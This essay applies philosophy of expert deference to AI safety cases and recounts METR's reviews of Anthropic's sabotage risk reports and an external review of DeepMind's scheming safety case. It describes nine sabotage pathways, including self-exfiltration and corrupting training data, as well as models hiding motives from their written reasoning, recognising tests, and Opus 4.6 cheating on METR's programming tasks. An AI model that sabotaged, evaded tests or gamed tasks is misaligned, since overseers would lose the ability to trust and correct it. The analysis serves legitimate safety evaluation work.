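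People are also poor judges of which side of that line they are on. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) describes an experiment by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning in which participants acted as doctors and diagnosed patients from symptoms that were helpful but imperfect guides. The participants began cautiously, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose quickly to well above their accuracy. The experimenters called this effect the "beginner's bubble". Beginners build a theory from a few cases, some of them flukes, and become modest again only after more feedback.

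A related mistake is for an evaluator to stop testing after a short run of clean results. In the same way, most people feel ready to judge a coin that lands heads five times out of five but not one that lands heads three times out of five, although five tosses are too few to tell the two coins apart.

Ballantyne and colleagues argue that competence requires both skill and what they call "scaffolding", the training, tools, colleagues and institutions that make good research possible. Without scaffolding, extra effort can make things worse. Amateur mathematicians have spent decades trying to divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with an unmarked straightedge and compass, although Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no such method exists. Ballantyne and colleagues recommend "humble inquiry", in which people first ask whether they are competent to answer the question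 and then act on the result, for instance by deferring or getting training.

They add that professional researchers have the same faults to a lesser degree, including a tendency to generalise from small samples. AI evaluators may be especially prone to these faults because they get little feedback. The harms in question are rare, so an evaluator who wrongly approves a model may never find out.

Levy thinks laypeople can still do "shallow research", which means deciding whom to trust by consulting reliable sources written for non-experts. They can also examine the evidence in an exploratory way, as a pupil does in a school experiment on Hooke's law, the rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A pupil who gets the wrong result concludes that the experiment went wrong, not that the law is false, and still comes to understand springs better. Levy allows that enough failures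 of different kinds can count against the official account, but even then the inquirer should normally consult people with more expertise before doubting it.

Levy also concedes that outsiders can sometimes have an advantage over experts, such as when powerful people hide evidence, or when experts depend on official sources for their work and will not risk losing access on a hunch. This matters for frontier AI because evaluators depend on developers for access to models and records. An evaluator who wants to be invited to the next assessment has a reason to be lenient in this one, so expertise alone does not make an evaluator's findings reliable.

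### Why experts should judge for themselves

If everyone deferred, nobody would have examined the evidence. Huemer recognises this when he answers the objection that most philosophers favour critical thinking, so deferring to them would mean rejecting his conclusion. He replies that he is addressing the experts, who cannot settle the question by polling one another until enough of them have assessed the argument on its merits.

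Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), builds a case for checking on this division of labour. For an individual expert, thinking independently need not bring any gain in accuracy, because an equally good colleague is just as likely to be right. The benefit goes to everyone who relies on the experts' agreement. To show this, Dellsén measures how far a group of n experts depend on one another:

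dependence = Pr(all n accept the hypothesis) / [Pr(expert 1 accepts it) × … × Pr(expert n accepts it)]

The ratio is 1 if the experts judge independently and rises as they follow one another. Now compare two groups that differ in dependence but are alike in two other respects. Each expert is as likely to accept the hypothesis as their counterpart in the other group, and if the hypothesis is true, both groups are equally likely to agree on it. The proof then takes three steps:

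1. Since the individual probabilities match, the less dependent group reaches full agreement less often overall.
2. It agrees just as often when the hypothesis is true, so it must agree less often when the hypothesis is false.
3. By Bayes's theorem, its agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the hypothesis is true.

The condition about agreeing on truths is hard to meet, because experts who copy one another will usually agree more often on truths as well as on errors. Dellsén shows that the result can hold without it, provided that the two groups' chances of agreeing on a truth differ by a smaller ratio than the groups' levels of dependence do.

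In a later chapter, *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* (2021), Dellsén imagines that a few powerful scientists proposed that humans are warming the climate and all the others simply trusted them. The 97% agreement among climate scientists would then give the public no more reason to believe the theory than the original group's word, just as five endorsements from one source counted as one for the regulator. The real agreement is persuasive because thousands of scientists came close to judging it for themselves.

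This exposes a gap in Huemer's list of outcomes. An inquirer who checks and ends up agreeing with the experts may gain nothing personally, but people who consult that inquirer as an expert gain a consensus that is harder to reach by mistake. An evaluator who examines a safety case and finds nothing wrong has therefore helped the regulator. Evaluators have little private reason to check, since deferring takes less work and may be just as accurate for them, so anyone who commissions a check should explicitly ask for an independent judgement.

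Some philosophers consider independence of this kind incoherent. Linda Zagzebski argues that people who trust themselves have no basis for trusting equally able and careful people less. Dellsén grants this about belief but applies the ideal of independence only to what experts say in their role as experts. For example, a doctor who gives a second opinion sets aside the first diagnosis and reports what the symptoms and test results show, even if she privately suspects the first doctor is right.

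Evaluators can report separately what they would conclude from the evidence they examined alone and what they believe after hearing the developer and other evaluators. If they publish only the second, a regulator who combines several reports will count some opinions twice.

Experts who all work through the evidence themselves take longer to agree and agree on fewer things. Dellsén acknowledges these drawbacks of independence but doesn't offer a way to weigh them. Dellsén's argument also covers only people whom others consult as experts. Laypeople should defer, because a reliable consensus is of no use if nobody relies on it.

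### What a novice can gain by looking

Matheson defends thinking for oneself, even for novices, as long as they still defer to experts about the answer. The main benefit is understanding. A logic student can know a rule is valid because her professor says so, but she has to work through it to see why.

Understanding also helps people respond to news. In Matheson's example, Bill believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine, then hears that some studies were seriously flawed. If he doesn't know that his source relied on those studies, he can't tell whether the news affects his belief. The manager of the hospital group with the AI coding agent could have the same problem. If the manager has read only the summary of the safety case, they may think little of hearing that the automatic filter was off for a night. A manager who has followed the argument will know that the limit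 of one damaging change in 10,000 depends on the filter, and will follow up. For a customer who has to supervise a system for months, this is probably the best reason to read a safety case they aren't qualified to judge.

Dellsén doubts that people have to evaluate the experts' claims in order to understand a subject. A student can learn from a teacher how a disease's infection rate depends on the number of people still susceptible, and so understand its spread better, without asking whether the teacher is right. If Dellsén is right, the hospital manager needs a clear explanation of the safety case but doesn't need to check it. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't change the practical advice, because the manager still has to learn how the parts of the argument fit together.

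Matheson also lists situations in which nobody can defer. There may be no time to consult experts, a novice may be unable to tell who the experts are, or the question may be so new that nobody else has considered it. A safety case for an unreleased model can easily raise a question that new.

Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, argues that a novice's investigation can benefit other people too. Someone who watches or joins in can learn how to question evidence, and may learn it more easily from a fellow novice than from an expert whose methods they cannot follow. The benefit is most likely under three conditions:

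- The novice has good general skills of inquiry, which the other person can recognise and partly lacks.
- The novice is really trying to find something out, rather than going through the motions.
- The subject is easy enough for the novice to make progress and for the other person to follow it.

A journalist who works through a published risk report in public, explaining each question as it comes up, could meet all three. But the value lies in working through the report. Winokur accepts that experts' testimony is better than a novice's, so an audience should not treat the journalist's verdict as evidence that the system is safe or unsafe. The argument gives a regulator a reason to let junior staff sit in on an evaluation, but not to pay a novice to carry one out.

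### Checking a few claims to learn whom to trust

One option between deferring on everything and checking everything is to check a few things very thoroughly. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky estimates that 99% of his beliefs rest on trust. Occasionally he suspends that trust and investigates one question until he can keep up with the experts on that narrow point.

Karnofsky's main example comes from GiveWell, which researches charities. Randomised trials had shown that insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria deaths, and a respected review had summarised the trials. Karnofsky and his colleagues read the review and many of the original studies. They found that researchers in some trials had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which charities do not do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the longer-lasting nets that charities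 now distribute. People also told the team that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets, but the team traced at least one set of supporting figures to a model that had assumed the nets worked.

The case for nets held up under GiveWell's investigation. Surveys suggested that people used them about 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, although doubts remained about insecticide resistance. Most of GiveWell's other investigations of this kind ended with more doubt.

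Both problems could occur in an AI safety case. A developer may have tested a safeguard under closer supervision than it gets in ordinary use, or may cite an estimate of harm that already assumes the safeguard works. A reader who accepts the summary wouldn't notice either problem.

Investigations like this take too long to do often, so Karnofsky uses them mainly to decide whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject in depth and looks for people who reason well about it and are open-minded and responsive, whether or not they agree with him. He then trusts them on the rest of the subject. An evaluator with two weeks and a 200-page risk report could do the same by tracing a few claims back to the raw records and watching how the developer's staff answer awkward questions.

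The evaluator should choose which claims to check, since a developer that knows the choice in advance can prepare those claims and neglect the others. A small sample can also miss every error. If four of a report's 40 factual statements are false, an evaluator who checks ten at random has about a 30% chance of picking none of the false ones. Karnofsky warns that an outsider can misread the part they have studied. Levy's point about narrow expertise applies to the developer as well, because a developer that reasons well about one subject may not reason well about another. A company with excellent cybersecurity tests may still have weak biological ones.

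### When the experts have not seen the evidence

Huemer's argument applies to an outside evaluator only if there is a consensus to defer to. There is no consensus on many claims in a safety case, because the case concerns one system and few people outside the company have any opinion about it. Huemer accepts that people may have to think for themselves about matters that nobody discusses publicly.

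Experts disagree on broader questions, such as how dangerous frontier AI is. Huemer would suspend judgement in such cases. A regulator can suspend judgement about the danger, but still has to either allow the model's release or block it.

Agreement among AI experts is more informative on some subjects than on others. Levy cites Philip Tetlock's finding that supposed experts predicted political and economic events no better than non-experts. A reviewer suggested to Levy that experts should be trusted most in fields where they get fast and reliable feedback. Engineers learn within minutes whether a filter caught a planted error, but nobody gets regular feedback on predictions of catastrophe. Levy maintains that a layperson would do no better alone even in fields without such feedback. That is probably true, but the lack of feedback is still a reason to hold the experts' conclusions with less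 confidence.

Suppose, finally, that outside experts do agree that a system is safe, but the developer has kept the decisive evidence confidential. An evaluator who has read the unredacted report, questioned staff and tested the model has important evidence that most experts lack. Huemer's argument assumes that the inquirer has no such evidence, so it does not apply here. The experts' greater number is no longer a good reason to think that the evaluator is the one who is wrong when they disagree. If the evaluator agrees with them, their conclusion is supported for the first time by the confidential evidence.

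An evaluator who has read only the published version has no such advantage, and can check the reasoning but not the conclusion. If all the outside evaluators have read only that version, nobody outside the company is well informed about the system. Their agreement is then not an expert consensus in Huemer's sense, and it adds little to a safety case that cites it as evidence.

The developer's own staff are harder to dismiss, since they have seen the evidence. Huemer permits people to rely on their own thinking when the experts are too biased to have assessed the evidence seriously, but he says the possibility of bias is not enough, because outsiders may be just as biased. A company's wish to release its product is some evidence that its staff are more biased than an evaluator who has no commercial stake. This is a stronger reason to doubt the staff's verdict on a borderline result than to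 doubt their count of the tests they ran.

Most of Huemer's argument still applies to members of the public, because someone with neither training nor confidential access is more likely to be wrong about a technical claim than an evaluator who has examined it. But they should give more weight to one competent evaluator who has seen the relevant evidence than to a hundred researchers who have not. A little research is enough to find out which claims the evaluator examined, what the developer withheld and who paid for the work.

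Matheson reports Huemer's view that choosing whom to trust is easier than answering the technical question. Huemer's example is that courts call experts to testify about technical matters but see no need for other experts to identify them. Levy is less optimistic, because impostors can easily imitate the signs of expertise. He thinks people have to rely on scientific and civic institutions to identify real experts. Institutions that could do this for AI evaluators are still new, so the public has less help choosing an evaluator than choosing a doctor.

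If no independent evaluator has seen the evidence, a member of the public has nobody suitable to defer to. Huemer's advice for people without a reliable consensus then applies, and they should regard the developer's conclusion as unproven rather than false.

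## METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

METR staff read unpublished evidence from Anthropic when they reviewed two of the company's sabotage risk reports. The October 2025 review covered the pilot report, which Anthropic wrote about Claude Opus 4 and also applied to the similar Opus 4.1. The March 2026 review covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both times METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

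### The pilot report and its nine pathways

Anthropic wrote the pilot for practice, since Opus 4 fell short of the capability level at which the company's safety policy would have required such a document. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the term "safety case" because it describes the existing risk and does not argue that the risk met a limit set in advance. One of its four authors was Holden Karnofsky, who also wrote about minimal-trust investigations. The work took about six months, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Most of the later months were spent asking staff who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond.

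The authors looked for the critical action a model would have to take on the way to a catastrophe, and settled on nine pathways:

1. doing deliberately poor work across safety research in general
2. sabotaging particular safety projects
3. planting flaws in code for later models to exploit
4. corrupting the training data of later models
5. leaking information to harm Anthropic
6. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
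7. running without authorisation inside the company
8. sabotaging research at other AI developers
9. distorting decisions in major governments

In the pilot, Anthropic made three general claims against all nine pathways: the model was unreliable at complex tasks, had limited ability to hide its reasoning on them, and had no lasting dangerous goals. It did not think these claims were enough on their own, so it also assessed each pathway separately. It was least able to rule out leaks, which it considered the furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm.

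### How METR carried out the first review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in an appendix. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft with the proposed redactions marked. It later shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples of data from its tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold. METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel, and could ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

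METR also wrote an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one with a brief explanation. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its measured abilities
- the company knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent
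- staff had not seen the model deliberately underperform on tests at any point in training
- the company had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential

Anthropic's answers remain confidential, but METR asked the company to let its employees read them. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic advertised for volunteers, and METR could also approach other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies.

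One interview is a weak test of a checklist answer. If the answer is false and one in five of the relevant employees knows it, a single interview has at most a 20% chance of exposing the error, while ten would have about an 89% chance if everyone answered frankly. The checklist is still useful without interviews, because it states assumptions that a reviewer would otherwise make silently, so an employee can recognise the false ones.

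### What METR concluded about Opus 4

METR agreed that each of the nine pathways contributed little risk. It also agreed with the claim about unreliability on complex tasks, for which it did not have to rely only on Anthropic because it had itself measured how long a programming task Opus 4 could complete. It mostly agreed with the other two general claims.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a particular claim but did not overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have overturned it. METR found no critical issues. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the original problems and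 METR raised some new ones.

Some of the minor issues concerned evidence that did not support the claim it was meant to support. For instance, Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. METR also asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

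### A disagreement about unspoken motives

METR's main disagreement was about the reasoning that Opus 4 writes before it answers. Anthropic had looked for signs of deceptive motives in this reasoning and in the model's behaviour, and had found few or none. It argued that a model with such motives would have had to hide them in every setting Anthropic observed, and to work out how to do so without writing any of that work down. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for a model so unreliable at complex tasks.

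METR replied that leaving a motive unmentioned might be a habit the model acquired in training rather than a complex task, much as a person can avoid an awkward subject without deciding to. In that case, finding no bad motives in the model's reasoning would be only weak evidence that it had none. METR thought this more plausible if training had discouraged the model from writing about bad goals, and Anthropic's confidential answers showed that training had done so to a limited extent.

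The same objection weakened the claim about dangerous goals. If Opus 4 could recognise a test of its goals without reasoning about it in writing, Anthropic could not rule out that this had affected the results.

METR had no evidence that Opus 4 had hidden goals. Its confidence in the overall conclusion fell only slightly, because the model's abilities were limited and earlier models had caused no comparable trouble. This seems reasonable, since METR had found a gap in one argument for a conclusion that also had other support.

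The review's most useful result came from a follow-up question about the same subject, and nobody had to test the model to get it. In its first answers to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunications that became clear only because of METR's questions, and said that the work with METR had sped up some changes in its practices.

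### The review of Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 was more than an exercise. The company had promised one for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on a difficult judgement about whether each model had crossed the capability threshold. It dropped the pathway about leaks and made four general claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
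2. Tests and monitoring found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Limits on the model's unwritten reasoning and long-term planning, together with Anthropic's safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with three of the claims but marked claim 3 "uncertain", because it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour by the model, including cheating on METR's own programming tasks, and suspected that the tests had missed other problems. In one set of measurements, it found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, though it had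 not tested the two models in the same way.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic questioned only the people who gave the worrying answer, this could reduce the number of such answers but not increase it, so the final count of zero is much weaker evidence than it looks.

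Anthropic and METR described the risk from Opus 4.6 in almost the same words as the risk from Opus 4, but the argument had changed. The pilot report could rely on Opus 4's frequent mistakes in long tasks. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so Anthropic had to depend more on evidence about the model's goals, which was the evidence METR trusted least. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is good evidence against common failures but little evidence against rare ones. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release could not use it, because it does not exist until after the release.

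### What changed between the two versions

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice. It received the first version on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR updated its review the next day. The total numbers of issues in each version are as follows.

| Version | Minor issues | Significant issues |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, earlier version of METR's review | 17 | 6 |
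| Opus 4, final version of METR's review | 9 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 report of 11 February | 15 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6 report of 3 March | 9 | 6 |

One of the two significant issues that disappeared was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, as the source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that such goals could also arise at other stages. The other issue was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training, but it remained uncertain whether the model could hide dangerous goals from the tests.

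Opus 4.6 was the same model in February and March, so the shorter list shows that Anthropic had improved its argument, not that the model had become safer. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is good advice for anyone who wants to judge how carefully Anthropic reasons without outside help.

### The value of a check that confirms

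A check that raises no alarm may still have been worth doing, because it could have raised one. In the earlier worked example, with five independent endorsements, about nine checks in ten would raise no alarm.

Neither of METR's reviews could have prevented a release. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, five months before the review, and Opus 4.6 was in public use before METR finished. A warning from METR could still have led Anthropic to withdraw or restrict a model, or to change how it trained the next one. That would have been useful, but probably less useful than a chance to stop an unsafe model before anyone used it.

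A clear result should also make people more confident that the system is safe. How much more depends on how often the reviewer would have objected to an unsafe system. With the error rates from the worked example, a clear result lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from about 1.3% to 0.9%. If the reviewer would have objected to 90% of unsafe systems, the probability would fall to about 0.15%. Nobody has measured this rate for METR's reviews. Anthropic could help measure it by planting a few false statements in a draft, with METR's consent, and counting how many the reviewers find.

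The reviews had other benefits that did not depend on the verdict. Anthropic's argument improved, as the falling number of issues shows, and METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a factual claim behind it. Anthropic says its edits to the pilot report during the review clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. A better argument still helps later readers see what would have to go wrong for the conclusion to be false.

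METR also reported publicly on the redactions, which ordinary readers could not assess themselves. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had weighed them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements. In the pilot, METR found that the redactions were small, justified and marked where they occurred. In the Opus 4.6 report, it found five and accepted them all, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Readers therefore have some assurance that Anthropic did not use redactions to hide an embarrassing result. This assurance does not cover everything Anthropic told METR privately, because METR did not assess whether all of that information belonged in the report.

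Finally, both organisations gained practice. Bowman calls external review "tricky to set up" and says it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for and which files to share. The first review took about ten weeks and the second about three. METR may have saved some of that time by doing less, since its account of the second review mentions more than two dozen questions but no checklist or interviews. METR later reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research. Practice is most valuable if companies keep using the process when a review is likely to go against them.

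A favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic had the power to veto publication of METR's second review. It reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic did not use the veto, though METR reworded its description of one minor issue to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them.

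### What METR took on Anthropic's word

When METR announced the first review, it said that it had assumed good faith on many points, and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. Across the two reviews, it relied largely or wholly on Anthropic for several facts:

- the increase in "effective compute" between models, which measures how much computation would produce the same performance if algorithms had not improved
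- most of the checklist answers, which METR could compare with only one employee's account
- the absence of any internal report that the company had breached its safety policy in relation to sabotage
- the result of a manual check on the 4% of Opus 4.6's training environments that an automatic scan for incentives to seek power had failed to cover

The estimate of the increase in computation is probably the most important of these. Anthropic argued that the good record of earlier models was reassuring because Opus 4 was similar enough to them, and the size of the increase bears directly on that argument. METR named the estimate among the only redacted material that affected its assessment, but could not directly verify it. METR's own measurements of the models' abilities offered some protection, since they would probably have revealed a huge hidden jump in ability.

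Honest developers make mistakes too. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic stated that it did not train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, though Anthropic did not give a percentage for that model. METR had not reported the error in its March review, although its questions had uncovered a similar problem with Opus 4 the year before.

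The safety research organisation Redwood Research estimates that a few hours' work would have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or "chain of thought", is a model's written reasoning), it suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code received. If the error affected 8% of episodes, the chance that all 100 samples would look normal is only about one in 4,000. Anthropic had already disclosed a separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

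Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's argument did not depend much on the model's reasoning being readable, so the error does not show that METR was wrong about the overall risk. But it does show that a reviewer can spend weeks on an argument and miss a false statement that a quick look at the raw records would probably have exposed. An evaluator with access to those records, perhaps one working inside the company, could choose the samples without relying on the developer to be honest or to understand its own systems.

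## A review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case from public documents

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read unpublished evidence, but most people who want to check a safety case have only what the developer has published. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, an April 2026 paper by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, describes how much six reviewers could assess from public documents. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

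### DeepMind's argument

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. They did not try to prove that the model had good goals. Instead they supposed that it had bad ones and argued that it lacked the ability to act on them. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can put to use.
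2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind was mainly concerned with a model that plants flaws in code, sabotages research or distorts people's decisions. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

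DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to support the second premise. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In one awareness test, a setting keeps the model's output too short for its task, so the model has to notice the limit and change its own configuration.

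A safety case can be very reassuring if it argues that a model needs two abilities to scheme successfully. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has enough stealth and a 30% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is only 6%. But if either ability were enough by itself, the chance that the model has what it needs would be 44%. Much of the reassurance therefore comes from the first premise, that a model needs both abilities, and DeepMind's tests did not examine that premise.

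### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about one day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI evaluation, although some had never worked on a safety case.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, developed with John Rushby. It separates a safety case's claims, arguments and evidence, much as Buhl and colleagues do. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step, and should accept the case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

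The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. They then tried to establish which decision the case was meant to support. Two of them checked the logic of every step; each took one branch of the argument, and they criticised each other's work. The team also made its own list of "risk pathways", the ways a model used inside Google might cause severe harm, to see whether DeepMind had missed any.

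Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In the first they criticized the use of test results, in the second the reliance on human oversight, and in the third the lack of any evidence about how DeepMind develops and manages its models. The third resembles the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers test a finished product and neglect the process that made it.

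The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter DeepMind's natural bias towards its own conclusion. Their main list contains 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of them, including that a model might act too fast for its human overseers. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

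### What DeepMind left undefined

DeepMind's main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y" could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind had not defined the harm or the deployment precisely enough for anyone to test the claim.

DeepMind gave no threshold for severe harm. In a related paper, its researchers had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that a developer must still say what its own claim covers. That demand is reasonable, because without a threshold nobody can say which incidents would prove the claim false. The reviewers set their own threshold at a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

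"Deployment Y" was also vague. DeepMind said the case applied to internal use, which might mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps engineers maintain Android or Google Cloud has far more opportunities to do damage than one used only by a research group.

It was also unclear whether "AI model X" included the tools and software around the model. The reviewers outlined a typical internal system with eleven components, including memory, tool access, automatic monitors and the people who approve the model's work. They concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model itself. This is a little harsh, because according to Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model has extra software in these tests to help it plan and reflect. But the tests still omit most of what a model would find in a real workplace. For example, a model with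 memory could gradually learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and a test confined to one session would miss this.

DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The reviewers objected that situational awareness and planning also make a model more useful, so DeepMind would spend those months trying to improve both abilities. They wanted DeepMind to state which observations would invalidate the case, instead of relying on a date.

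### Whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth

DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change and the usual controls failed to stop it, so the harm did not require stealth.

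Knight Capital lost less than the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike counts as a counter-example. DeepMind could also reply that it was talking about deliberate sabotage, whereas these incidents were both mistakes. That reply only partly works, because a hostile model could make the same kind of change on purpose, and a colleague who would overlook an honest mistake would probably overlook sabotage that looked the same. The model would need only enough stealth to seem careless once, which is much less than the most skilled humans have, though it would probably need more to pursue a long and complicated plan.

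The reviewers only briefly mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale. It is arguably a better example, because a trader there deliberately hid his positions and cost the bank several billion euros in 2008.

Some of the reviewers' risk pathways involve no scheming. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, the assistant changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and Google Cloud customers around the world lose service. The assistant needs only the ability to write code. This pathway contradicts the headline claim, which covers any severe harm, but not the narrower claim about scheming that DeepMind defended. DeepMind could fix this by rewording the headline claim.

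The safety case was missing evidence about oversight, which rewording would not supply. DeepMind labelled its evidence on this point "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI models with employees, and no formal threat model or worked examples.

### The premise labelled "expert consensus"

DeepMind also claimed that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. It described its evidence as "expert consensus". The reviewers looked up the two works it cited in support, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra and a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

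Cotra describes a model that acquires unwanted goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own situation. Such a model needs some situational awareness, but Cotra does not say how much or how to measure it. Ngo and colleagues also treat situational awareness as important for deception. DeepMind cited them on this point but left out their discussion of failures that do not require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

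DeepMind cited three more papers on how much situational awareness matters. Two mainly measure it in existing models. The third is closer to what DeepMind needed because it connects a model's knowledge of itself to its ability to act on that knowledge, but it does not establish a danger threshold either.

| Claim | Support in the works DeepMind cited |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety | Good |
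| A model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately | Good |
| A model without "basic" situational awareness cannot cause severe harm | Little |

The safety case depends on the last of these claims. If a model can do severe harm with less than basic awareness, then failing a test of basic awareness does not show that it is safe. In the earlier numerical example, the chance that the model has everything it needs is 6% if it needs both abilities and 20% if it needs only stealth. A reader who considers these two possibilities equally likely should put the chance at 13%, about twice the 6% that follows from DeepMind's premise.

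Anyone who deferred to the experts at this point would have missed the problem. They would have been trusting DeepMind's staff to report correctly that the experts agreed and what they agreed about, while believing they were accepting the judgement of a whole field. The phrase "expert consensus" gives readers a reason to stop checking, so a mistake in a claim of consensus is more likely to go unnoticed than a mistake in a table of test results.

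The reviewers only had to compare what Cotra and Ngo wrote about situational awareness with the claims DeepMind needed their work to support. They could do this without knowing more about the subject than Cotra or Ngo. Huemer's argument for deferring to experts does not count against this kind of check, because people have to find out what the experts think before they can defer to them. A careful reader could do the check in a few days, with no access to the model.

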